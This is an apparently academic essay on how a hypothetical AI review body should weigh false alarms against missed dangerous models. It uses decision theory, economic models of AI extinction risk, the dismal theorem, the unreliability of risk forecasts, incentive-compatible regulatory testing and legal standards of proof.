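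The model includes factors that the sum leaves out. Without spending, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. People care only about their own lives, and losing a dollar matters more to them the fewer they have left. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is halved, the best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP. If instead spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%.

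Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share of that risk from none to all, and the price of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the final version, a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still concludes that at least 1% is justifiable in most scenarios. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and someone who thought risks below 0.1% were most likely would get many more zeros.

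Jones uses his price of a life to calculate a budget, but the review body can also use it to calculate a cost ratio. If halting a safe model costs $1 billion, a miss that was certain to kill every American would be 3.4 million times as bad as a false alarm. A dangerous model is not certain to do that, so the body has to multiply 3.4 million by the probability that it would. If the probability is one in 1,000, the ratio is 3,400, and if it is one in 100,000, the ratio is 34. Jones's whole range for the price of a life changes the ratio by only a factor of three, which moves the threshold by about 0.55. Estimating the probability that a miss ends in extinction is therefore the harder part of the calculation.

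If a false alarm halts a safe model that would have saved 1,000 American lives through better medicine, its cost rises from $1 billion to $11 billion, and the ratio falls elevenfold. This complication is realistic, since Jones found in earlier work that people might accept fairly large risks of extinction from an AI that also lowered mortality.

Counting future generations raises the ratio. When Jones adds a single future generation the size of the present one, and values each of its lives at twice an average American's remaining life, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Longtermists, who think that the effects of present choices on the far future matter most, would add many more people. Counting a trillion future people on the same terms as the eight billion now alive multiplies the loss by about 126 and lowers the review body's threshold by 2.4 points. Shulman and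 Thornley object that the longtermist argument would oblige governments to reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments cannot use it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes.

Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, and nobody can infer a price of life from it without knowing how many deaths the lost output prevented. The $10 million figure is also limited, because it comes from policies that change each person's risk slightly. Multiplying it by a whole population assumes that everyone dying is exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths, and many people would say it is worse.

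### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman thought calculations like these could fail altogether for some catastrophes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what economists now call the dismal theorem, which concerns how much people today should give up for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future.

Today's value of a future unit of consumption depends on how poor people may become, because an extra unit is worth more to someone who has less. With the degree of risk aversion that Jones assumes, a person whose consumption falls to a tenth of its former level values an extra unit 100 times as much. Today's value is the average of the unit's values at each possible level of consumption, weighted by the probability of each level.

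Weitzman assumes that nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and that people must learn this from a limited number of observations. Their uncertainty then has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of worse and worse outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Each time consumption falls by a factor of about 2.7, an extra unit of it becomes 7.4 times as valuable, but the probability shrinks only as a power of the number of falls. If that power is ten, 51 falls are only about 18% less probable than 50. The value of an extra unit multiplied by the probability therefore eventually grows with each further fall, and the sum over all possible falls is infinite. More data would raise the power, but no finite amount of data would make the sum finite.

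For the review body, the cost of a miss is an average over many possible disasters. This average is infinite if disasters can be arbitrarily large and their probability falls too slowly as their size grows. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) derives fat-tailed losses for AI systems that pass a critical point, but only in a toy model that uses no data and assumes runaway damage is possible.

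The theorem's weak point is that its infinity comes from levels of poverty that no one could survive. After 50 falls, consumption is already far below what could keep anyone alive. Weitzman makes the answer finite by adding a figure like the value of a statistical life, applied to the extinction of civilisation or of the natural world. He calls this figure "presumably very big" but has to impose it from outside, and it is the number the review body is looking for. Jones gets a finite answer in the same way, because in his model people lose only the value of their remaining lives in an extinction.

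Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the replies to Weitzman into three groups. Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, pointed out that an infinite value for the first extra unit means only that people should transfer something to the future, not that they should give up everything, because the next unit is worth less once they have done so. Millner accepts the mathematics but notes that it assumes a guaranteed transfer, whereas cutting emissions only makes extreme warming less likely.

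Millner shows that if prevention only thins the tail, the expected loss is finite when the tail is thin enough relative to the damage and to people's risk aversion. With a common estimate of the tail, a finite loss requires risk aversion below 1.5 under a standard climate model's damage estimate, and below 1.15 under a steeper estimate of Weitzman's. Jones assumes 2, so his calculation would no longer give a finite loss if it were changed to allow open-ended poverty.

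A second group of critics disputes the fat tails, but Millner finds their objections valid only for Weitzman's original set-up. He thinks the third group is right that the usual formula for the value of consumption, in which value falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, is unsuitable for catastrophes. A more general formula gives finite results even with fat tails.

That repair does not settle how bad a catastrophe is for society. Individuals rarely pay large sums to avoid very unlikely disasters, which suggests that they do not regard any loss as infinitely bad. But Millner proves that society's combined valuation can be unbounded even if each person's is bounded, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total, however few they are. The review body therefore could not set its ratio just by surveying what people would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe. The usual formulas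 also use average welfare to evaluate a future, which is a poor measure of the harm when an event kills people. Millner prefers to count each life by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed level, which reduces the weight given to catastrophes.

Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them. The basic idea holds for AI, where the worst plausible loss, not the typical one, determines most of the cost of a miss. But an infinite cost is a poor guide even for someone who wants maximum caution. If a halted model could still leak, the expected cost of a hit is also infinite, and the difference between the costs of a miss and a hit is undefined. If a false alarm could delay a technology that would have prevented extinction from another cause, its expected cost is infinite too. The formula then gives no threshold.

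### Probabilities that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) challenge the other half of the calculation, the probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate the risk is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. Extinction by AI has no comparable cases. Another way is to use a theory, as astronomers do to estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. Nobody has such a theory for technological progress and its governance. That leaves personal judgements, which differ widely.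 In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Among forecasters with a record of accuracy on other questions, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the high figures from the experts were at least 100 times the low figures from these forecasters.

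If the review body's estimate of the probability that a miss ends in extinction becomes 100 times higher, its cost ratio does too. A ratio of 100 becomes 10,000, and the body halts 90% of safe models instead of 16%.

Good track records don't resolve the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Showing that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks by a factor of 10,000, and no one could tell from the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts.

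They accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to using such numbers in policy. They think a government that restricts its citizens must be able to justify its reasons to them, and that the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

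The best reply, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that, and add that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The commenter asks why policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. This matters for the review body because halting a model does no good if the risk is negligible, so a body that applied Narayanan and Kapoor's test strictly would release every model. That amounts to setting the threshold by the lowest estimate in the range, which is no more neutral than setting it by the highest.

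Defenders of forecasting add that "negligible" is also an estimate, and a vaguer one than a percentage. This is fair, but it doesn't make the percentages accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor show that no body could claim authority for a threshold merely because a formula produced it, but not that a body can set one without taking some view of the risk.

### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto uses the expected-cost formula to determine when regulators of AI should act on the precautionary principle, which has more than twenty definitions. In its weak form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement shifts the burden of proof. The form he calls super-strong goes further and forbids an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, which, taken literally,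 requires certainty.

His answer for the weak form uses the two ends of the ROC curve. If a miss is bad enough relative to a false alarm, the best threshold is so low that practically any evidence would lead to a halt, so the regulator should show a red light at once rather than wait for more of the same evidence. If a false alarm is bad enough relative to a miss, practically no evidence would lead to a halt, and the regulator should show a green light. Between the two is an amber zone, where the regulator should wait and monitor.

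How close to the end of the curve counts as red or green depends on how small a chance of a surprise the regulator can ignore. With the closeness that Kaivanto uses in his illustrations, red begins for the review body when the best false-alarm rate exceeds about 99.6%, and green when the best hit rate falls below about 0.4%. The table gives the cost ratios at which this happens if one model in 100 is dangerous:

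| Discriminability of the test | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.07 | 0.07 to 147,000 | above 147,000 |
| 1 | below 4 | 4 to 2,300 | above 2,300 |
| 0.5 | below 23 | 23 to 420 | above 420 |
| 0 | below 99 | none | above 99 |

The amber zone shrinks as the test gets worse. With a discriminability of 0.5, even a score that only one safe model in 250 falls below is just four times as probable for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Evidence that weak can change the decision only if the expected costs of the two errors were nearly equal before the test. With a worthless test, the expected costs alone determine the decision, and any difference between them pushes the regulator to one extreme or the other.

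If developers game a test so that its discriminability falls from 2 to 1, and the body finds out, a body with a cost ratio of 10,000 moves from amber to red and should halt every model, including theirs. Averaging four independent scores would instead raise discriminability to 4, and red would begin only at a ratio of about 12 billion. A body that thinks a miss could be millions of times as bad as a false alarm therefore has a strong reason to improve its test, since a good enough one would let it release safe models without ignoring the danger.

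Kaivanto uses the same result to explain political polarisation. People who have stopped trusting the science behave as if discriminability were zero. Of these people, those who assign misses a higher expected cost than false alarms want to shut AI development down, and those who think the reverse want no restrictions, even though neither group holds an absolute principle.

Some people do hold absolute principles, or "protected values", and the model doesn't work for them. Someone who counts a miss as infinitely bad is in the red zone with any test short of a perfect one, while someone who counts a lost innovation as infinitely bad is always in the green zone. Kaivanto finds the second attitude in some versions of the "innovation principle", which industry groups promote as a counterweight to precaution. Because no test result would change either side's mind, he limits the model to finite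 costs. With finite costs, the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible, since each describes one end of the same curve.

Kaivanto also uses the model to argue that ignoring risks below some tiny probability, a common proposal for avoiding fanaticism, makes sense only if the cutoff depends on the costs. For the review body, a cost ratio of 1,000 puts a danger in the green zone if it affects fewer than about one model in 1.5 million. At a ratio of one million, the cutoff is one in 1.5 billion.

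Setting the costs requires more than estimating the damage from a disaster. The regulator must first specify the measure it is considering, because a halt, a delay and a limited release cause different losses when they are mistaken. It must then count the dangers that the measure creates. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, some substitutes turned out to be toxic in animal tests, and some added to global warming. Such side effects raise the cost of both hits and false alarms, which makes a warning harder to justify. A warning is easier to justify if better tests are on the way, because mistakenly releasing a model now also removes the chance to decide later with better evidence. The cost of a miss should include that loss.

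Kaivanto thinks regulators can find out what errors would cost for a narrow product by putting it through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that usually lasts about six months and limits how many people a mistake can hurt. The limit keeps the product in the amber zone while the regulator and the firm work out those costs. He thinks this is impossible for general-purpose models, because careless users, careful users and criminals can apply them to an open-ended list of purposes, and copies cross borders easily. Nobody can list every possible intervention and what each mistake would cost, so nobody can identify the costs the formula needs. Even for narrower products, he expects opposing interest groups to contest every figure.

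His argument shows that the review body cannot list every cost. An incomplete list can still be useful, however. If it omits only harms from releasing dangerous models, its total is a lower bound on the cost of a miss. But open-ended uses also bring unlisted benefits, which raise the cost of a false alarm. A lower bound on the cost ratio therefore needs a lower bound on the harm of a miss and an upper bound on the loss from a needless halt.

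### Break-even tests

A break-even test asks how bad a miss would have to be before a particular policy was too strict. The first step is already done for the review body, since a 5% cap has an implied cost ratio of about 27 when one model in 100 is dangerous. Suppose again that a needless halt costs $1 billion, the price of 100 statistical lives. The cap is then too strict if the average missed model kills more than about 2,700 people whom a halt would have saved. The break-even number of deaths per miss rises as danger becomes rarer:

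| Base rate | 5% cap | 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,700 | 700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27,500 | 7,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.75 million | 700,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 275 million | 70 million |

In the first row, the test can settle the matter without putting a number on the harm of extinction. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans. A member of the body who thinks that a missed model has even one chance in 480 of causing an equally deadly pandemic should reject the 5% cap, and the possibility of worse outcomes strengthens her case. Her estimate is still a judgement, but she has much more to go on than someone estimating the chance of extinction, because pandemics have a historical record. If she puts the chance at one in 20, her estimate could be 24 times too high without changing her conclusion.

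The test is much less decisive further down the table. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the same pandemic justifies rejecting the 5% cap only if a missed model has at least a 1 in 47 chance of causing it. At one in 100,000, an expected toll as high as Covid-19's is not enough to reject the cap. If fewer than about one model in 290 million were dangerous, even the certain death of all eight billion people now alive would not be enough, and the case against the cap would depend on counting future generations. The figures also rise in proportion to the cost of a needless halt. If a developer could show that one costs $100 billion, the first figure in the table would rise from 2,700 deaths to about 270,000. That loss falls on the developer and its customers, and the total does not account for whether this is fair.

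Jones also has a break-even test. Spending nothing on AI risk is the best policy only if the product of two numbers is below one: how effectively spending removes the risk, and how much the removable part of the risk is worth to people, in years of income. With his main assumptions the product is 3, so spending something is worthwhile even if he has overstated one of the numbers by a factor of two. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and the best policy is to spend nothing. The break-even risk is about a third of 1%, close to the median of 0.38% among the skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Their figure covers the whole period to 2100, whereas Jones's risk arrives within about a decade, so theirs would be lower on his timescale. By this test, most of the AI experts' estimates justify spending, but many of the skilled forecasters' estimates do not. The test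 can resolve a dispute only when all the estimates that people take seriously are on the same side of the break-even risk.

Even then, the test shows which way to move but not how far. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact figure for spending, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Similarly, if the review body knows only that the cost ratio exceeds 27, it should relax the 5% cap, but it can't tell by how much. At a ratio of 100 it would halt 16% of safe models, and at a ratio of one million nearly all of them.

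An upper bound on the ratio helps limit disagreement. Suppose the members of the body agree only that the ratio is between 100 and 10,000. Anywhere in that range, they should halt a model that scores above 0.99 and release one that scores below −1.31. Those two groups include 84% of dangerous models but only about a quarter of safe ones, so the members would mainly disagree about whether to halt the other three-quarters of safe models. If they used the average of four independent scores, they would disagree about only 18% of safe models and 2% of dangerous ones.

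## When other people pay for false alarms

Suppose the members of the review body agree that, for society as a whole, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Whoever sets the threshold may still get it wrong, because the two errors rarely affect that person in the same proportion as they affect everyone else. When a safe model is halted, its developer loses money and its customers lose something useful, but the official who signs the order loses almost nothing.

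### Private and social cost ratios

To find the cost ratio on which someone will act, multiply the social ratio by the share of a miss's cost that the person feels, and divide by the share of a false alarm's cost that the person feels. A warner who feels the whole cost of a miss but only a tenth of the cost of a false alarm acts as if the ratio were 10,000. A developer that bears the whole cost of a halt but feels 1% of the cost of a miss acts as if it were 10. With the same test as before and one model in 100 dangerous, the expected-cost rule gives these results:

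| Who sets the threshold | Private cost ratio | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Average cost to society per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who feels both costs in full | 1,000 | −0.16 | 56% | 98% | 0.71 |
| The warner | 10,000 | −1.31 | 90% | 99.95% | 0.90 |
| The developer | 10 | 2.15 | 2% | 44% | 5.60 |

The developer's threshold has a far higher expected cost to society than the warner's. As with errors in the base rate, the order reverses when misses are less serious, and the warner's becomes the worse of the two. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, society's expected cost per review would be 0.07 with the best threshold, 0.10 with the developer's and 0.17 with the warner's.

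Feeling only a small share of the costs doesn't by itself distort the threshold. An official who feels 1% of each has a private ratio of 1,000 and makes the right choice. But the same official has too little reason to pay for a good test. Compared with halting every model, the test saves society 0.28 units per review and the official only 0.0028. The warner in the table gains about 0.005, because the test changes the decision for only one safe model in ten. A warner like this will be slow to spend money on the better tests that developers of safe models need most.

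The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the developer's side of the problem as a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so companies may not have enough reason to reduce them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "priced liability wedge" for how much unchecked risk affects a firm's profits, and argues that as the wedge approaches zero, spending on checks falls towards the feasible minimum. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose AI systems raise the damage from security breaches. In the model, when outsiders bear part of that damage, the firm deploys at least as much AI as is socially best. These are theoretical results, and none of them measures the share of harm that a real developer bears, so the 1% in the table is only an illustration.

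A developer may ignore the risk of a catastrophe even if it would suffer all the harm itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human cognitive tasks, where the winner takes nearly everything. If one developer waits, its rival deploys and gets the prize, and everyone runs the same risk of disaster as if the first had deployed. Because the risk is the same either way, only the prize affects the decision. A worse disaster therefore doesn't slow the race, but it lowers the social value of deploying, so there are more cases in which a developer deploys although society loses.

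In the expected-cost formula, this developer's M − H is close to zero, because halting its own model averts almost nothing. This assumes that the rival is certain to deploy at the same risk. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race does, a large enough shared risk can make mutual restraint stable. A review body with power over both rivals is in a better position than either of them, because its halt can avert the disaster.

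### How an applicant's incentives can fix an error rate

Drug companies have a similar interest in approval, and economists have worked out how a regulator can use it. Tetenov's *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) studies a regulator who commits to a test and a company that knows whether its drug works. The company decides whether to pay c for a clinical trial, and it earns b if the drug passes.

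A company with a useless drug expects to earn b times the probability of a false approval, so it pays for the trial only if that probability is above c/b. If the regulator keeps the rate of false approvals below c/b, no such company applies. The regulator then loses nothing even in the worst case, so the rule is minimax. The cap comes from the applicant's finances instead of convention.

This reasoning also explains why a regulator might put a strict limit on one error before considering the other. Tetenov (2014), in an earlier draft titled *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, points out that ordinary decision theory has trouble justifying that order of priority, because it weighs both errors together. But once applicants respond to the test, the harm from useless drugs jumps when their chance of approval passes c/b. Below c/b, they do no harm because nobody submits them.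 Above it, anyone with a worthless idea can expect to make money by applying, and Tetenov thinks the supply of worthless ideas may be almost unlimited. A strict limit treats error rates just below and just above it very differently, which is odd in most settings but roughly accurate here.

The resulting cap varies between drugs. Tetenov's (2017) lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimate an average cost of $119.2 million for the final phase of trials and an average profit of $802 million from approval, which gives a cap of 14.9%. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which sell 5.5 times as much as the average, the cap is 2.7%. The $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug, which Tetenov uses as a stand-in for profit because an earlier study found the two about equal.

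In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) show how a fixed rate of false approvals can fail. In their example, a trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing it while a good one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by applying. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. If companies then applied with 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless, although the test is the same. Lowering the rate of false approvals to 0.5% would make applying with a useless drug unprofitable again.

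Bates and colleagues applied the same calculation to simplified versions of the standards of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that trials cost $50 million. If the agency requires success in two trials, a placebo has about a one in 1,600 chance of approval, and submitting one loses money on average unless approval is worth about $100 billion. If success in either of two trials is enough, a placebo passes 4.9% of the time, and submitting one yields an average profit of $444 million when approval is worth $10 billion. They concede that their calculation omits lawsuits, damage to reputation and sceptical insurers, and that companies seldom know for certain whether a drug works. The figures therefore exaggerate how tempting it is to submit a placebo.

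Their remedy replaces a single approval threshold with a licence that limits the company's earnings according to the evidence. A company that pays C for a trial may earn at most C times an e-value. If the drug is useless, the e-value averages no more than 1, so a company that knows this can't profit on average. A company with a good drug and a possible profit of R, choosing freely among such licences, will pick the one that lets it earn R if the likelihood ratio is high enough and nothing otherwise. This is a Neyman–Pearson test with a false-approval rate of C/R. The regulator doesn't have to know R, because choosing the right test is in the company's interest.

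The scheme also works in stages. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, allow evidence to accumulate and the company to stop whenever it likes. Suppose a developer pays $10 million to enter, and may earn $50 million once the evidence of safety reaches 10 and another $100 million once it reaches 20. If the model is dangerous, the evidence has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Each permission is then worth at most $5 million on average, so together they are worth no more than the entry cost. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas call the guarantee asymmetric because it puts the regulator's interests ahead of the applicant's. A safe developer has no matching assurance of getting a licence.

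Approving a useless drug corresponds to a miss in a warning system, because the regulator lets through something it should have stopped. The incentive theory therefore justifies a cap on misses. If a legislature borrowed the 5% convention from drug approval to protect developers from false alarms, it would be applying it to the opposite error.

Suppose a developer pays a $5 million fee for a review and clearance is worth $500 million. To deter applications from developers who know their model is dangerous, the body has to keep its miss rate below 1%. That requires a threshold of −0.33, at which it halts 63% of safe models. Developers of safe models would still apply, because a 37% chance of $500 million is worth far more than the fee. If clearance were worth $5 billion, the miss rate would have to be below 0.1% and the body would halt 86% of safe models, unless it raised the fee to $50 million.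 Tetenov similarly suggests that regulators who can't abandon conventional error rates can change the cost of applying or the reward for approval instead.

If the deterrent worked perfectly, nobody would submit a dangerous model and every model the body halted would be safe. Its critics could point to a record of nothing but false alarms. That record would look the same if dangerous models didn't exist, so it wouldn't be evidence for or against the body.

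A strict test also deters some developers of safe models. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count good products that nobody submits among the regulator's errors, because cheap drugs and drugs for rare diseases may not earn enough to justify a trial. A university whose safe model was worth $10 million would not pay $5 million for a 37% chance of clearance, and no count of false alarms would include its model. When Hossain and colleagues fitted their model to three categories of drugs, the usual 5% level agreed well with median revenues. This doesn't show that 5% is right, since regulators and companies have spent decades adapting to it.

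This works only if developers know roughly what they are submitting. Tetenov extends the result to applicants who are unsure, but assumes that they hold beliefs the regulator would accept. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will apply however strict the test is. The fee won't have discouraged it, so the body has to rely on the test to catch the model.

### People who never asked to be tested

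The cap of c/b depends on applicants being free not to apply. Tetenov shows that if trials take place whether or not companies want them, the regulator can avoid losses in the worst case only by approving nothing. The same is true of the review body if a law makes reviews free and compulsory for every model. A developer with a dangerous model then risks nothing by being tested, so c is zero, and so is the cap on misses that would deter it.

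Many people harmed by a false alarm have even less choice. A false alarm may halt a model that would have helped to find a treatment a patient is waiting for. A monitoring system may suspend the account of someone who has done nothing wrong, and a flood warning may send a family out of their home for a night. None of these people applied for anything, so there is no application fee from which to calculate an error rate, and a limit on the harm to them needs a moral argument.

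The argument starts from the fact that, under the expected-cost rule, an innocent developer's risk depends on somebody else's estimate of the stakes. The chance that the review body halts a safe model rises from 2% at a cost ratio of 10 to almost 100% at a million, although the model is the same. The developer can dispute the evidence about the model, but this rarely helps at a ratio of a million, because hardly any safe model scores low enough to pass. Nor can the developer refute the estimate, because nobody can check it. Under a 5% cap on false alarms, developers face the same small risk whatever anyone believes about the stakes, so a warner gains no power over them by exaggerating.

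This argument seems to me strongest for the patient and the suspended account holder, who pose no danger to anyone. It seems weaker for a company that chooses to build a product that might harm the public and keeps the profits if it doesn't. But if there were good evidence that half of all new models would cause a massacre, hardly anyone would insist on the 5% limit, so defenders of the argument need to explain when the limit should no longer apply and who decides.

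### Standards of proof

Criminal courts demand strong evidence before imposing burdens on people who may be innocent. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* defines the principle as minimising false convictions even if this leads to more false acquittals and more errors overall. This resembles a cap on false alarms, with false convictions as the false alarms.

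A standard of proof applies to the probability that the accused is guilty given all the evidence, whereas α is the probability of a conviction given innocence. The criminal standard has the form of an expected-cost rule with a cost ratio below one. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi read judges' versions of Blackstone's saying as estimates of the relative costs, and want courts to tell jurors how certain they must be. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the cost ratio is one to ten and a juror should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 91%. Kaivanto cites work that puts "beyond a reasonable doubt" above 99%.

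Civil cases usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Between the two is "clear and convincing" evidence, which the US Supreme Court required in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), according to the summary on Justia, a legal database. The case concerned a man whose mother had asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. This is a closer parallel to a warning than a criminal trial is, because the purpose is to prevent harm. Courts give no percentage for the middle standard, but the table assumes 75%. It shows what would happen if the review body adopted each standard with one model in 100 dangerous:

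| Standard | Probability of danger needed | Implied cost ratio | Score needed | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 50% | 1 | 3.30 | 10% |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 1 to 3 | 3.85 | 3% |
| Blackstone's ten to one | 91% | 1 to 10 | 4.45 | 0.7% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 99% | 1 to 99 | 5.60 | 0.02% |

Even the weakest of these standards would make the body almost useless. Courts can use them partly because, by the time a judge hears a case, somebody has already found particular reasons to suspect a particular person. If half the models that reached the body were dangerous, the 75% standard would put the threshold at 1.55, and the body would catch 67% of dangerous models while halting 6% of safe ones. The law also requires less evidence for lighter burdens. British police, for example, need only reasonable grounds for suspicion to stop and search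 someone. A review body could similarly require little evidence for extra testing and much more for a permanent ban.

Some legal scholars think the criminal standard is too strict. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that Blackstone's principle became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes. It also argues that the principle's modern defenders, who say false convictions do more harm than false acquittals, consider only the harm within each case. The philosopher Larry Laudan tried to estimate the harm outside the courtroom. According to Rutgers' review of his book *The Law's Flaws*, he estimates that a person in the United States has an annual risk of about one in 22,700 of being falsely convicted of a violent crime, and about one in 2,300 of becoming the victim of a violent criminal whom the courts wrongly freed. He concludes that false acquittals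 do much more harm.

Critics reply that Laudan misuses crime statistics, exaggerates the risk of becoming a victim and understates the harm of a false conviction. His data also leave doubt about how much a lower standard of proof at trial would help. His blog post *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent* (Laudan, 2015) reports that police arrested 232,000 people for violent crimes in 2008 who were not convicted, and that only 6% of them went free after a trial. A lower standard would directly affect only that 6%, though prosecutors might also drop fewer cases if they expected to win more of them.

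### Whom a cap leaves out

Laudan's comparison points to the most serious objection to a cap on false alarms, which is that the people who would suffer from a miss are third parties too. They didn't choose to be exposed, they can't check the developer's estimate of the danger, and the 5% cap gives them only the protection that remains after the developer's is set. At the review body, this lets 36% of dangerous models through. A cap on both errors would treat the two groups alike, but the body's test is too weak to hold both rates to 5%.

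A defender of the cap may argue that the state itself imposes a halt on a developer, but only fails to prevent a catastrophe that a developer causes. Many people think governments have a stronger duty not to harm innocent people than to protect them from others. This distinction matters somewhat if the body only publishes warnings, but much less if nobody may release a model without its clearance, because giving clearance is also an act.

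People also might not all accept the cap if they didn't know whether a false alarm or a missed warning would harm them. Laudan's figures concern a population in which any citizen might be falsely accused or attacked. With AI, few people own a developer, but everyone would be exposed to a catastrophe. A halted model has more customers than owners, and the customers' losses are the better argument for a cap.

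A cap also limits how often the body harms innocent developers, but not how much any of them loses. Suppose 100 developers submit safe models. The 5% cap allows the body to halt five of them permanently, at a loss of $200 million each. It forbids delaying all 100 by two weeks, at a loss of $10 million each, because the false-alarm rate would be 100%. The total loss is $1 billion either way, and many people would call the shared delay fairer. Grünwald's cap on the average loss would permit both, so it doesn't protect the five developers either. Protecting them requires a limit on each developer's loss.

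A developer whose model the body has already halted will probably care about a different number, the share of halted models that are safe. Before the review, a developer with a safe model can take comfort from having only a 5% risk of being halted. Afterwards, it learns that 89% of halted models are safe, and that the body proposes to keep all of them off the market. A standard of proof would protect this developer, since requiring a 75% probability of danger keeps the share of false warnings below 25% if the body's probabilities are accurate. But when the test is weak and danger is rare, this standard lets nearly every dangerous model through.

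### Paying for false alarms

Compensation deals directly with the size of each loss. If the review body had to pay developers for needless halts out of its own budget, it would take into account the cost it now ignores. A warner who counts only a tenth of that cost would return to the social ratio of 1,000 by paying nine-tenths of each developer's loss.

Suppose that the body reviews 20 models a year, that a needless halt costs $1 billion, and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad. At a threshold of −0.16, the body would owe about $11 billion a year for needless halts, compared with about $1 billion under the 5% cap. The extra $10 billion would reduce the expected cost of misses by $69 billion, so the payments would be worthwhile at that ratio. A legislature that refused to fund them would show that it did not believe a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a needless halt, or that it believed this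 only when others were paying.

The source of the compensation matters as much as the amount. If the treasury pays, developers recover their losses, but the officials who set the threshold bear no new cost. If the money comes from the body's own budget and the body doesn't pay for misses, the threshold may be distorted in the opposite direction. A body that bears the full cost of a false alarm and only 1% of the cost of a miss acts like the developer in the first table, and halts 2% of safe models. Charging the body for one type of error corrects the threshold only if it already bears the full cost of the other.

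The body also can't pay only for false alarms if nobody learns which halted models were safe. It could compensate every developer it halts, with almost no effect on the best threshold, but that would reward developers for submitting dangerous models. At a threshold of −0.16, the body halts 98% of dangerous models. If a developer receives $20 million for each halt and pays $5 million for each review, submitting a worthless and dangerous model earns it an average profit of about $15 million. Developers would soon start submitting Tetenov's unlimited supply of bad ideas.

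A safer scheme would make halts temporary and pay for the delay only if further tests cleared the model. Those tests would have to be substantially better than the original one, and the body would have a motive not to run them. An independent tester could reduce that problem. No scheme could make up for every loss, because money can't compensate a patient who died before a halted model was cleared.

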